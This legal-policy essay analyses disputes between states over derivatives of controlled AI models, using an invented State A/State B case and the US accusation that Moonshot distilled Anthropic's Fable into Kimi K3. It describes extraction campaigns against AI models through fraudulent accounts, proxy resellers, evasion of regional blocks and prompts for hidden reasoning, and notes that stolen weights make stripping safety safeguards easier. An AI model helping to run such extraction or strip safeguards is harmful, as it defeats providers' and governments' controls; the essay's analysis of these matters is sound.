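# Adjudicating disputes between states over derivatives of controlled AI models

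## Controlled models, their derivatives and what a dispute must settle

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. A state may restrict who can receive a capable model's weights, or who can use the model at all. A dispute over a derivative arises when such a state (the complainant) alleges that a model hosted in another state (the respondent) descends from a model the complainant restricts, and the respondent denies it.

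No treaty deals with disputes of this kind and no tribunal exists for them. A government bringing or answering a claim must rely on law made for other purposes: export controls, the general rules on state responsibility, trade and investment treaties, and the inspection systems of arms control. The subject stopped being hypothetical in April 2026, when the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to extract the capabilities of US models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a policy paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), discusses the charge in detail.

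### How one model comes from another

A developer first designs the model's architecture, the arrangement of mathematical operations that turns an input into an output. The outputs are meaningless until the model is trained. In training, the developer feeds in large quantities of data while an algorithm evaluates the outputs and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule by which the US Commerce Department set out to control weights, explains why governments care most about the weights. Architectures are often public, or a competent rival can reconstruct them, but producing the weights of a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. The finished weights are files, so anyone who holds a copy can run the model, alter it, send it anywhere instantly and strip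 out the safeguards against help with weapons or cyberattacks more easily than an outside user could.

Several kinds of derivative require that file. The simplest is a copy under a new name. Fine-tuning continues the training on new data, which adjusts the existing weights. Pruning removes weights that contribute little, and quantization stores the remaining ones with less numerical precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging corresponding weights, so a merged model can derive from both a model that a state controls and one that anyone may use.

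A developer can distill a model without having its file, by prompting it (the teacher) and using the responses to train another model (the student). Much distillation is ordinary business. CNAS mentions that Black Forest Labs distilled its own image generator into smaller versions and that OpenAI offers customers distillation tools. The paper also describes four ways a rival can use a teacher. The rival can prompt it to write training examples, reveal its step-by-step reasoning, filter errors from a dataset, or grade the student's attempts during training.

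The last two, grading and filtering, are hard to cover in a legal definition because the student may never see a sentence that the teacher wrote. A definition based on "training on the teacher's outputs" clearly covers grades. It covers filtering less clearly, since the student learns from other people's text and the teacher only chooses which text to keep. Once one firm's model has absorbed a teacher's abilities, other firms can also distil from that model, so a statute or treaty would have to specify how many generations of models count as derivatives.

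For a lawyer, though, the most important difference is between a model made from stolen weights and one distilled from answers obtained through an account. Someone who steals weights has the object that the control protects. In distillation, the weights never leave the provider's servers, and the provider itself sends every answer, usually for payment. Any wrong lies in how the customer obtained access, for instance by evading a geographic block or using false credentials. CNAS considers that such conduct may amount to wire fraud or breach the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Those offences concern the account and do not make the student model itself unlawful, so a complainant who wants the model withdrawn needs another legal basis.

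### How a state comes to control a model

The US weights rule of January 2025, now defunct, is the fullest example of control by export licence. It created an entry on the US list of controlled items, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models (those whose weights are unpublished) trained on 10²⁶ or more computational operations. Sending such weights to any country required a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security would presume against granting one unless the destination was the United States itself or one of 18 close partners, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. The rule also covered weights that foreign developers had produced abroad on advanced chips made with US technology.

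Later training counted towards the total. If a developer had trained a closed model on 9×10²⁵ operations, the model was below the threshold, but another 2×10²⁵ operations of fine-tuning would have put it over. The bureau specified that controlled models trained abroad remained under the rule even if someone fine-tuned or quantized their weights on ordinary hardware. The rule did not control published weights. It also exempted published weights that someone had trained further, as long as the extra training used no more than 2×10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, whichever was higher.

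Even at its strictest, the US control on weights covered derivatives made from the weights file but largely missed students, the models trained on a controlled model's outputs. The count covered the operations used to train the model in question but not the collection and curation of its training data, so it apparently ignored a student's reliance on its teacher. A foreign firm could have used 5×10²⁵ operations to train a student entirely on a controlled model's answers and stayed below the threshold. The bureau also placed no new restriction on access through an application programming interface (API), the channel by which software sends prompts to a model and receives its answers.

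Commerce announced in May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, that it would rescind the rule and meanwhile not enforce it. On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule remained legally in effect because Commerce had not yet completed the repeal procedure. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed it on November 19, 2026, with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, confirms that the repeal also removed the entry for model weights. The new rule instead restricts the supply of large amounts of computing power, through data centres anywhere, to companies headquartered in China and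 other countries under a US arms embargo.

This leaves an awkward period of about eighteen months. If someone had taken closed weights out of the United States in March 2026, for example, the US government could have cited a rule then in force. The other side would have replied that Washington had publicly said it would not apply that rule.

Models can also be controlled through conditions on access. The provider may refuse customers in certain countries or forbid customers to train other models on the answers. A government may impose conditions too, though ordinary export controls are poorly suited to this. As of early June 2026, according to CNAS, the bureau did not regard answering prompts through an API as supplying a controlled item. A US provider might therefore have been able to serve even a firm on the Entity List, Commerce's register of foreign parties to which exports need a licence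 that it usually refuses. Governments can also single out particular models, as the United States did later that month with export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026) describes these controls as "unprecedented".

A treaty could bind the government of the country where a derivative turns up, which licence rules and terms of use do not. Licence rules bind exporters and others within reach of the controlling state's law, and terms of use bind the customer who accepted them. No states have yet made such a treaty, but they could agree, for example, that none of them will host derivatives of listed models. The same treaty could define "derivative", name a forum and provide for inspections.

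### An invented dispute: State A, State B and Models T and S

Suppose a developer in State A trains Model T using 3×10²⁶ operations and keeps the weights closed. State A has a licensing law copied from the US rule of 2025. The developer's terms exclude customers in State B and forbid anyone to train a competing model on T's answers. A private firm in State B then publishes the weights of Model S, which performs about as well as T. State A says that S derives from T, while State B says the firm trained S independently.

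The facts behind the accusation can take two forms:

- *Copied weights.* An employee of T's developer smuggles out the weights. The firm in State B fine-tunes them, changes the name and publishes the result as S.
- *Distillation.* The firm buys access to T through resellers that disguise where the requests come from. It collects several million answers, trains a model of its own on them and publishes that as S.

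In both variants, State A can download S and examine it for as long as it likes. It does not have the firm's training records, and it may not know at first which variant it faces.

Publication also gives State B a legal argument. State A's law, like the US rule it is based on, exempts published weights, and S is published. State A would answer that nobody can free a stolen file from control by posting it online. That seems right in principle, but it is better to write it into the law beforehand than to argue it afterwards. A second exemption hurts State A more. The US rule exempted any closed model trained on fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model. With S in circulation, that threshold rises to roughly T's level, and closed models in State A trained on between 10²⁶ and about 3×10²⁶ operations are no longer controlled, regardless of who built them or how S came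 about.

### Five questions

Whoever decides State A's complaint has to answer all five questions below. The questions are separate, so State A could lose the case even after proving beyond doubt that S is a copy of T.

1. *Which rule was broken, and does it bind State B?* With copied weights, State A can show that the employee exported a controlled item without a licence. With distillation it may have only the developer's terms of use and some false account details. In neither variant has State B broken anything merely because a person or firm broke State A's law. State A needs an obligation that State B itself owes, whether from a treaty or from general international law.

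2. *Who hears the case, and by what right?* International courts have no general power over states: because states are legal equals, a court can judge one of them only if that state has agreed, in a treaty, by a standing declaration or for the particular case. State B has little reason to agree once the accusation is public, so State A will usually have to find a consent that State B gave earlier and for some other purpose. That consent also limits the first question, since a court whose power comes from a trade treaty can normally decide only whether someone broke the trade treaty. State A's own agencies need no consent from State B to impose sanctions, but then State A is judge in its own cause.

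3. *Does S descend from T?* A lineage test starts from the assumption that the suspect model is independent of the original's training run, and reports a p-value: the probability of a match at least as strong as the observed one if that assumption were true. A very small p-value is strong evidence against independence, but it is not the probability that the firm copied T, and it does not identify who took what. Mere likeness in behaviour is much weaker evidence. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that models trained independently on similar data can resemble each other more closely than a true derivative resembles its parent. State B's lawyers will want that finding in the record, above all in the distillation variant, where S has no inherited weights to examine. CNAS, which is in no doubt that distillation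 is happening on a large scale, concedes a related point: the pattern of strengths in Chinese models fits distillation and fits equally well a decision to concentrate on commercially useful skills.

4. *Does State B answer for what the firm did?* A private company built S, and a state does not answer for a company simply because the company is on its territory. State A must either attribute the conduct to State B, for instance by showing that State B's officials directed it, or show that State B had a duty of due diligence and failed to take reasonable steps. If the employee who took T's weights was working for State B's intelligence service, the theft at least is State B's own act. A firm buying answers from resellers leaves State A with the harder task of proving what the government knew and what it could have stopped.

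5. *What follows if State A is right?* It may want the firm to withdraw S, State B to see that the weights are deleted, compensation, or permission to retaliate. Publication has already put much of this out of reach, because strangers in other countries hold copies; the Bureau of Industry and Security gave the difficulty of stopping further spread after even one diversion as a reason for presuming against licences in 2025. The variants part company here too. An order to destroy a renamed copy of T takes from the firm little that was ever its own. A distilled S also contains the firm's engineering, its computing budget and whatever other data it used, and an order to destroy it would take all of that as well.

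## The accusation against Moonshot's Kimi K3 as a case file

The closest real counterpart to State A's complaint is the American accusation against Kimi K3, a model the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026. US officials allege distillation, meaning that Moonshot trained K3 partly on answers from Claude Fable 5, then the most capable public model from the American company Anthropic. The accusation does not involve stolen weights. No tribunal has heard it, and the US and Chinese governments have argued over it in press statements, social media posts and a cybersecurity advisory.

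### How the accusation developed

The earliest figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on February 23, 2026. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a prompt and its answer) to three Chinese developers using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, so the developers went through resellers. Anthropic says Moonshot's prompts focused on coding, computer vision and the use of software tools, and later on reconstructing the reasoning behind Claude's answers.

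The White House took up the charge on April 23. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, set it out in NSTM-4, a memorandum to federal agencies. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes his reference to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*.

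The State Department then accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable described in TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. Quartz adds that the department told its embassies worldwide to raise the matter. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, describes July meetings in Chengdu where US Commerce officials warned Chinese regulators that some collection of model answers could amount to intellectual-property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. According to a US official, they said they were open to acting against actual theft but made no concrete commitments.

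Moonshot released K3 in the middle of that month, with 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights). The company ranked it behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and ahead of every other model it had tested, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*. On July 22 Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable, using "a sophisticated internal platform" to switch between access methods and avoid detection. He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and used others in Thailand. A tribunal would treat the chip allegation separately from the distillation allegation, because obtaining the chips could breach US chip controls whatever data Moonshot trained K3 on. Other officials repeated the charge of theft and threatened sanctions.

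The fullest version of the accusation is a joint advisory, AA26-251A, which the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued on September 8. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) summarizes it. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed the US models that each had targeted. Moonshot's list had 18 models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

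Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) quotes the agencies' central allegation that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. The company allegedly used the data for supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples) and reinforcement learning (training on graded attempts), both of which normally come late in a model's training. These details make the September allegation more precise than the July one, though the agencies don't quantify "significant".

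### How long Moonshot could have used Fable

Fable had been on the market only briefly when K3 appeared. Anthropic released it on Tuesday, June 9. On Friday, June 12, the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Chow (2026) reports in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the government lifted the restriction on June 30. A Moonshot employee said Fable was public again on July 1.

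| Period in 2026 | Status of Fable 5 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to June 12 | Available to the public | about 3 days |
| June 12 to June 30 | Closed to foreigners by order, and off for all customers | about 18 days |
| July 1 to July 15 | Available again | 15 days |

Foreign users had access to Fable for about 18 of the 37 days between its release and K3's. Moonshot was never an eligible customer, but resellers could have supplied it with access on those days, though not during the rest of that period, when they had none to resell.

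The employee, Randy Xian, replied sarcastically on X, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS" (quoted in Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). He did not mention the three days in June. China's Ministry of Commerce made the same argument more generally on July 27, when it complained that Washington had ignored the "extremely short interval" between the releases of Chinese and American models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

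The dates weaken one reading of the accusation, that Moonshot built K3 from nothing on Fable's answers. Moonshot could hardly have built a model of this size that way in five weeks, so most of what K3 can do probably came from somewhere else. The dates weaken the charge the agencies made in September much less, because a developer can add new examples to a nearly finished model in the last stages of training. Answers collected between June 9 and June 12 would have reached Moonshot more than a month before the release.

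Collecting enough answers would not have been an obstacle either. Anthropic later reported that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 requests to Claude in one ten-day period, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. At that rate, Moonshot would have collected about 90,000 answers in the three days in June, and about 540,000 in all 18 days. The Reuters investigation describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to further train a 72-billion-parameter model. K3 is nearly forty times larger, so this comparison cannot establish how much Fable's answers would have improved it, but it does suggest that Moonshot could have collected a usable dataset. Moonshot could also plausibly have reacted quickly enough. In February, Anthropic described MiniMax redirecting nearly half its traffic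 to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

The ministry's point also doesn't address Moonshot's use of older Claude models. Anthropic's February figure of 3.4 million exchanges predates Fable by more than three months. By September, Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot. The agencies date Moonshot's campaign to at least mid-2025, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Moonshot seems unlikely to have had early access to Mythos, Fable's more powerful sibling. Anthropic had shown a preview of Mythos to a few partners from April, but it said all the campaigns it found had targeted its generally available models.

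If Moonshot used Claude's answers to build K3, the older Claude models are at least as likely a source as Fable. This is awkward for Washington because the June order did not cover the older models. Anthropic said at the time that "access to all other Anthropic models will not be affected." The order did cover Fable, but it was in force only while the model was switched off. Whenever Moonshot could have bought Fable's answers, the barriers were Anthropic's own terms of service and regional restrictions.

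### What kinds of evidence exist

Anthropic's account logs, which record who sent what to Claude, are the strongest evidence in the case, but outsiders have seen almost none of them. The company wrote in February that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome." It published totals, a description of each campaign and one sample prompt, which it called an approximation of the real ones. It identified the developers from internet addresses, the technical data attached to requests and other signs of shared infrastructure, and other companies confirmed this "in some cases". For Moonshot, it wrote that request data matched the public profiles of senior staff, which would be striking evidence if a neutral examiner could check it.

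Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with Moonshot and has long supported export controls on China. A tribunal would not accept the company's summary of the logs without checking it, though Anthropic's interest is no reason to dismiss the logs themselves.

A larger difficulty is that logs show what Moonshot collected but not what it trained K3 on. Anthropic came closer to showing what a model was trained on in MiniMax's case, where it caught the campaign before the resulting model came out and checked the timing against the company's product plans. It has published nothing comparable linking Fable's answers to K3.

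The later figures are larger but have the same limit. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. WDEZ, an American broadcaster, reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July alone. Anthropic also accused Moonshot of passing its customers' live conversations to Claude and keeping the responses as training data. The Next Web adds that Moonshot allegedly presented those responses to customers as Kimi's and used 5,380 fraudulent accounts over the ten days. In late October, when newspapers were still citing the September disclosures, EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) pointed out that the disclosures do not measure how much Chinese developers as a whole depend on distillation.

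*Intelligence.* Kratsios's remark about an internal platform implies that someone had seen inside Moonshot or had inferred its workings from traffic, but he did not say which. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) notes that he presented no evidence that Fable's answers had gone into K3. The September advisory describes methods in far more detail, but the agencies did not publish the underlying material. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stresses, falls short of alleging that Beijing directed them.

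The documentary evidence is public. For its November investigation, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, and found that distillation of American models had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. For example, Alibaba researchers described in 2025 how they had used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write and refine training material for smaller versions of the company's Qwen model. A January policy package from eight government agencies encourages distillation in manufacturing, though Reuters found no instruction to distil American models. This background makes the accusation against Moonshot more believable, but a tribunal asked about one model would want documents about that model.

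*Model behaviour.* Moonshot set July 27 as the date for publishing K3's full weights, so outsiders could study the model without the company's cooperation. Yet nobody appears to have published a lineage test comparing K3 with Fable or any other Claude model. The one official outside test, by the British AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed cyber capabilities instead. On July 23 they reported that K3's were significantly below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. That finding hardly helps either side, because Anthropic had restricted what Fable would discuss about cybersecurity, and a model that learned a great deal from Fable might still have learned little about hacking.

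A lineage test would be hard to design because many fingerprinting methods identify a model by its writing style, and a student model need not write like its teacher. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) readily distinguished teachers from their students in known pairs from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, and found the Mistral pair almost perfectly separable. A difference in style between K3 and Claude would therefore not clear K3.

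*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test for distillation itself. The examiner collects answers to the same prompts from the suspect model and from several reference models that did not learn from the teacher model. The examiner then uses the teacher to score each answer by how likely the teacher would have been to produce it. If the suspect's answers consistently score higher than the reference models' answers, the p-value falls and the case for distillation grows stronger.

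Applied to K3, this test would run into three problems:

- Anthropic does not publish Fable's internal scores, so it would have to run that part of the test itself or let a neutral examiner do so.
- Clean reference models may be scarce. Anthropic says seven Chinese labs have distilled Claude. If some of the reference models learned from Claude too, their answers would also score well and K3 would look more innocent than it is.
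- A positive result could come from an older Claude model with similar habits, so the examiner would have to test several Claude models as possible teachers.

The examiner should also run the published weights on independent machines. If Moonshot forwarded customers' prompts to Claude, some of its online service's answers may have been Claude's own, and a test of the service could find a match that is not evidence about K3.

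### What China answered

The Commerce Ministry replied to the July accusation on July 27 and to the advisory on September 9. In the second reply, it called the allegations groundless and promised countermeasures if Washington acted on them (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Together the replies contain four objections, some of which are better than American officials have acknowledged.

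The ministry was largely right in July that Washington had offered no evidence. Even OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said that week that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from his company's systems. The objection is weaker now, because Anthropic has given specific figures and the agencies have named models and methods. These claims are still assertions by interested parties, but they are detailed enough to call for a specific answer, and neither reply gives one. The ministry's July statement says the accusations lack evidence but never says that Moonshot did not use Claude, so it is more carefully worded than the flat rejection Georgetown University's translators took it to be.

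The objection that the accusation has no legal basis seems the strongest of the four. A Chinese intellectual-property specialist told Caixin Global that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Several AI experts pointed out after the July accusation that a model's output is not copyrighted. Anthropic can complain of broken terms and false accounts, but, as in the invented case of Model S, neither makes the model unlawful or puts the other state in breach of an obligation. Still, Chinese officials said at the Chengdu talks that they were open to acting against distillation where it amounted to theft, which suggests that Beijing considers some distillation open to legal challenge.

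Nobody seriously disputes the ministry's next point, that distillation is a common and neutral technique. Anthropic and Kratsios both say that it has legitimate uses. On July 24 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter with Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face urging policymakers not to confuse distillation with unauthorized data acquisition. Meta advertised its use of distillation in training an open-weight model it released in August. But the American complaint is about how Moonshot allegedly got the answers, through false accounts and disguised locations. The July reply does not mention the accounts or the locations, nor does the September reply as Chen and Li report it.

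The United States faces two charges of a double standard. The ministry says that many US companies have distilled Chinese models, but it names none. Even if they have, a company that works from openly published weights does not need a false account to reach them. The second charge, raised in CyberScoop's reporting, is more uncomfortable. Leading American developers built their models from other people's writing, often without permission, and are defending lawsuits over it. This has no bearing on whether K3 descends from Claude, but it would make it hard for the United States to argue that training on someone else's text without consent is wrongful in itself.

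### What a tribunal would still lack

The public record makes it likely that Moonshot used Claude extensively and against Anthropic's rules. That Fable's answers went into K3 is possible on the dates and unproven. To decide the point, a tribunal would need at least the following:

- *Anthropic's original logs for June 9–12 and July 1–15.* They should show whether accounts tied to Moonshot queried Fable itself, how often and for what.
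- *Moonshot's training records for K3.* The most useful item may be a saved version of the model from before June 9. If that version already performed like the released K3, Fable cannot have contributed much. If performance jumped afterwards, the data from those five weeks would deserve close study.
- *The basis for the claim about Moonshot's internal platform.* The United States may be unwilling to reveal its sources, but a tribunal could give little weight to a conclusion that it has no means of checking.
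- *A lineage test by an examiner whom both sides accept.* It would need access to Fable's scores, with older Claude models included as possible teachers.
- *A formal answer from Moonshot.* None of the six firms responded to requests for comment on the advisory, and Xian's post is an employee's joke about dates. The company should have to say whether it used any Claude model for K3, which ones and when.

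Only Anthropic, Moonshot and the US government can supply most of this, and no one currently has the authority to make any of them do it.

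## Choosing the rule said to be broken and a forum that can hear it

State A can use its own export law to prosecute the employee who smuggled out Model T's weights, but a claim against State B needs a rule of international law that binds State B and a forum that State B has allowed to apply it. State B breaks no such rule merely by declining to help enforce the export law, just as State A may decline to enforce State B's censorship law. A lawyer should look for the rule and the forum together, because usually no court can hear claims under the rules that best fit the facts, and the one system State B probably cannot avoid, at the World Trade Organization (WTO), applies only trade rules.

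### Sovereignty and non-intervention

If State B's own agents took the weights, State A would most naturally claim that they violated its sovereignty. Governments disagree about how sovereignty applies to computer networks. France treats any unauthorised penetration of its systems by another state as a breach of sovereignty, while the United Kingdom has said since 2018 that no such separate rule exists. State A should check its own past statements on the question before it makes this claim.

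CCDCOE's *Scenario 09*, a worked example from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, is close to the copied-weights variant. A foreign military unit, an embassy diplomat and a company insider steal trade secrets from technology firms. The analysis finds that the diplomat and the insider might have violated the victim state's sovereignty because they acted on its territory, though this applies to the insider only if he was working for the foreign state. It does not reach that conclusion about the military unit, which operated from its own country. State A therefore has a better claim if an employee copies T's weights inside its territory on State B's instructions than if a hacker takes the same file from abroad, although the French test would remove that difference.

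Chatham House, the London think tank, would reject the claim in either case. It argues that sovereignty protects functions that only a state performs, and that running a private company's computers is not one of them. Its example is the 2014 attack on the Sands casino company, which investigators suspected Iran of carrying out. The attackers destroyed a great deal of data by wiping hard drives, yet the United States treated the attack as a crime and did not call it a breach of international law. The rule against intervention adds little, because it requires coercion. North Korea was arguably coercing someone when it hacked Sony Pictures to stop a film, but someone who quietly copies T is not trying to make State A do anything.

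State A's best reply is that licensing the export of weights is a function only a state performs, and that State B's agents defeated it. This argument is probably too broad, because most spying breaks some secrecy law of the target country, and states have never accepted that all such spying violates sovereignty. According to CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage*, most of the experts who drafted the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential unofficial study of the law on cyber operations, thought that an operation does not become lawful merely because it is espionage. A minority thought espionage was an exception to some rules. The prevailing view is that customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of state practice, does not ban economic cyber espionage.

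Diplomatic law provides a firmer rule. If an officer at State B's embassy used the premises to direct the employee who did the smuggling, State B breached the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. State A could expel the officer, but the breach would give it little legal basis for controlling Model S.

None of this helps much with distillation, because even the French test requires a state to have penetrated a computer system, and the firm only sent prompts to T.

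### The promises of 2015

Two political commitments describe the wrong more exactly. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on President Xi Jinping's state visit records that the United States and China agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies a competitive advantage. Two months later, at Antalya, the G20 leaders affirmed that no country "should conduct or support" such theft. In *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, a note for the US Congress, Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues (2015) wrote that China appeared to be accepting for the first time the American distinction between spying for national security and stealing for business.

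Neither text is a treaty. The US-China pledge appears in a press document that also covers the ivory trade and a tourism year. A lawyer might point to Xi's speech in Seattle that week, which promised that China's government would not "engage in commercial theft". A state can bind itself by public statement, as the International Court of Justice found in the 1974 *Nuclear Tests* cases when it held France to its announcements that it would stop testing in the atmosphere. But the Court looks for a clear intention to be bound and reads such statements narrowly. Xi was restating a political understanding, so the argument would probably fail.

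The wording causes trouble even if a state relies on it only politically. It is not clear that an employee who walks out with a drive has committed "cyber-enabled" theft. Distillation happens over a network, but State B will deny that it is theft. US agencies have alleged only that Beijing was likely aware of the Chinese campaigns, and awareness is less than support.

The 2015 arrangement was more useful as a channel for communication. Each side promised to respond promptly to requests about malicious cyber activity and to cooperate with investigations, and the two set up a ministerial dialogue with a hotline. State A could use a similar arrangement to send State B a list of fraudulent accounts and ask who ran them. A refusal to answer would prove nothing by itself, but it would help State A if it later had to show what State B knew.

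### Treaties on trade secrets and cybercrime

The WTO's agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, requires members to protect undisclosed business information. CCDCOE finds no consensus that TRIPS covers espionage by a foreign state, and Malawer concluded in *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage* (2015) that an effective remedy would need a creative reading of the agreement. TRIPS fits better where a private firm holds the secret and State B's law gives the firm no way to stop others from misusing it.

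The "Phase One" trade agreement that the United States and China signed in January 2020 is more specific. China agreed that misappropriation of trade secrets includes electronic intrusion, inducing someone to breach a duty of secrecy, and using a secret despite a duty to limit its use. Copying weights fits this language well, but distillation fits only if T's answers contain a trade secret. The agreement provides no tribunal, however. Disputes go from officials to the US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice premier, and if they fail to agree, the complaining side may suspend some of its own commitments.

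Chinese regulators accept that a model can contain trade secrets. MLex's *China charts broader trade secret protection for specialized AI models* (2026) reports that in August the market regulator publicised what it called the country's first trade-secret enforcement case over an industry-specific large model, with protection extending beyond source code. A respondent with such a record could hardly deny that weights can be secret, but it could insist that T's developer sue in its courts first. International law normally requires a company to exhaust the remedies available in the respondent's courts before its state can claim for the company's injury. State A might escape that requirement by arguing that the developer had no relevant connection with State B because it never did business there.

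Cybercrime treaties suit the fraudulent accounts better. The Budapest Convention requires its parties to criminalise listed offences, including illegal access to computers, and to cooperate in investigating them. Rollins and colleagues pointed out that the United States had ratified it while China had not signed. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, imposes similar duties and is open to every state. If both states had joined such a treaty, State A could complain that State B had no suitable offence in its law or refused to investigate. The American Society of International Law has warned that legal-assistance treaties work badly when the requested state is accused of sponsoring the crime. Even full cooperation would lead to prosecutions but leave Model S online.

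### What a new treaty would have to say

Treaties do not normally apply to acts that ended before they entered into force, so the choice of verb in a treaty on AI models would matter a great deal. A ban on *making* derivatives of listed models would not cover a firm that finished S the year before. If the treaty instead forbids *hosting* them, State B is in breach for as long as it lets S run on servers in its territory, whenever the firm built it.

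The definition of a derivative must also expressly cover distillation. Drafters could forbid all training on a listed model's answers, which would prohibit much ordinary business, or only training on answers obtained by using false identities or evading a block. The narrower version seems easier to negotiate, given what Chinese officials said in Chengdu. But it would give State A more to prove, because a match between S and T would not show how the firm opened its accounts.

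### Why distillation is the harder claim

T's weights are plainly a trade secret. American law, as Tishler (2026) explains in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out, and that the owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Closed weights meet both conditions. A firm that fine-tunes a smuggled copy is using the secret itself.

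T's answers are different because the developer sells them. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that ordinary outputs cannot easily count as secret when anyone with an account can obtain them. Studying a product one has bought is reverse engineering, which American law permits. European law is slightly more favorable to State A because the EU's 2016 trade-secrets directive allows contracts to restrict reverse engineering.

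State A has a weak case if it relies on the contract alone. State B did not accept the developer's terms, and if a reseller opened the accounts, the firm that trained S may not have accepted them either. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* adds that a breach of terms is not automatically a wider legal wrong, and that proxies make it hard to prove who used which account, what they intended and what harm they caused.

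*When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, a newsletter essay, argues the opposing view that the reverse-engineering defence protects someone who owns the product outright, not someone who accepted terms and then broke them. It argues that deception through fake accounts and disguised routing is an "improper means" of acquiring a secret, relying on *Compulife v. Newman*, a 2020 decision of a US appeals court. The defendants in that case had used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. The court held that taking so many quotes by machine could amount to misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote.

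Tishler can easily imagine a court applying this to distillation, though she knows of no published decision that does. Sokhansanj thinks the case does not extend to distillation, because the plaintiff had a proprietary database and also alleged that the defendants had copied its code. Sokhansanj has the stronger argument. The bot was copying a compilation that already existed, whereas T generates most of its answers only when someone asks. More importantly, improper means matter only if there is a secret to acquire, and a false name on the account does not make a public answer secret. State A would have to argue that the secret is the ability behind the answers, and that several million answers together reveal it. No court has yet accepted that argument. Even Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which advocates severe sanctions, calls the status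 of extracted outputs a novel question and favors relying on national-security powers instead.

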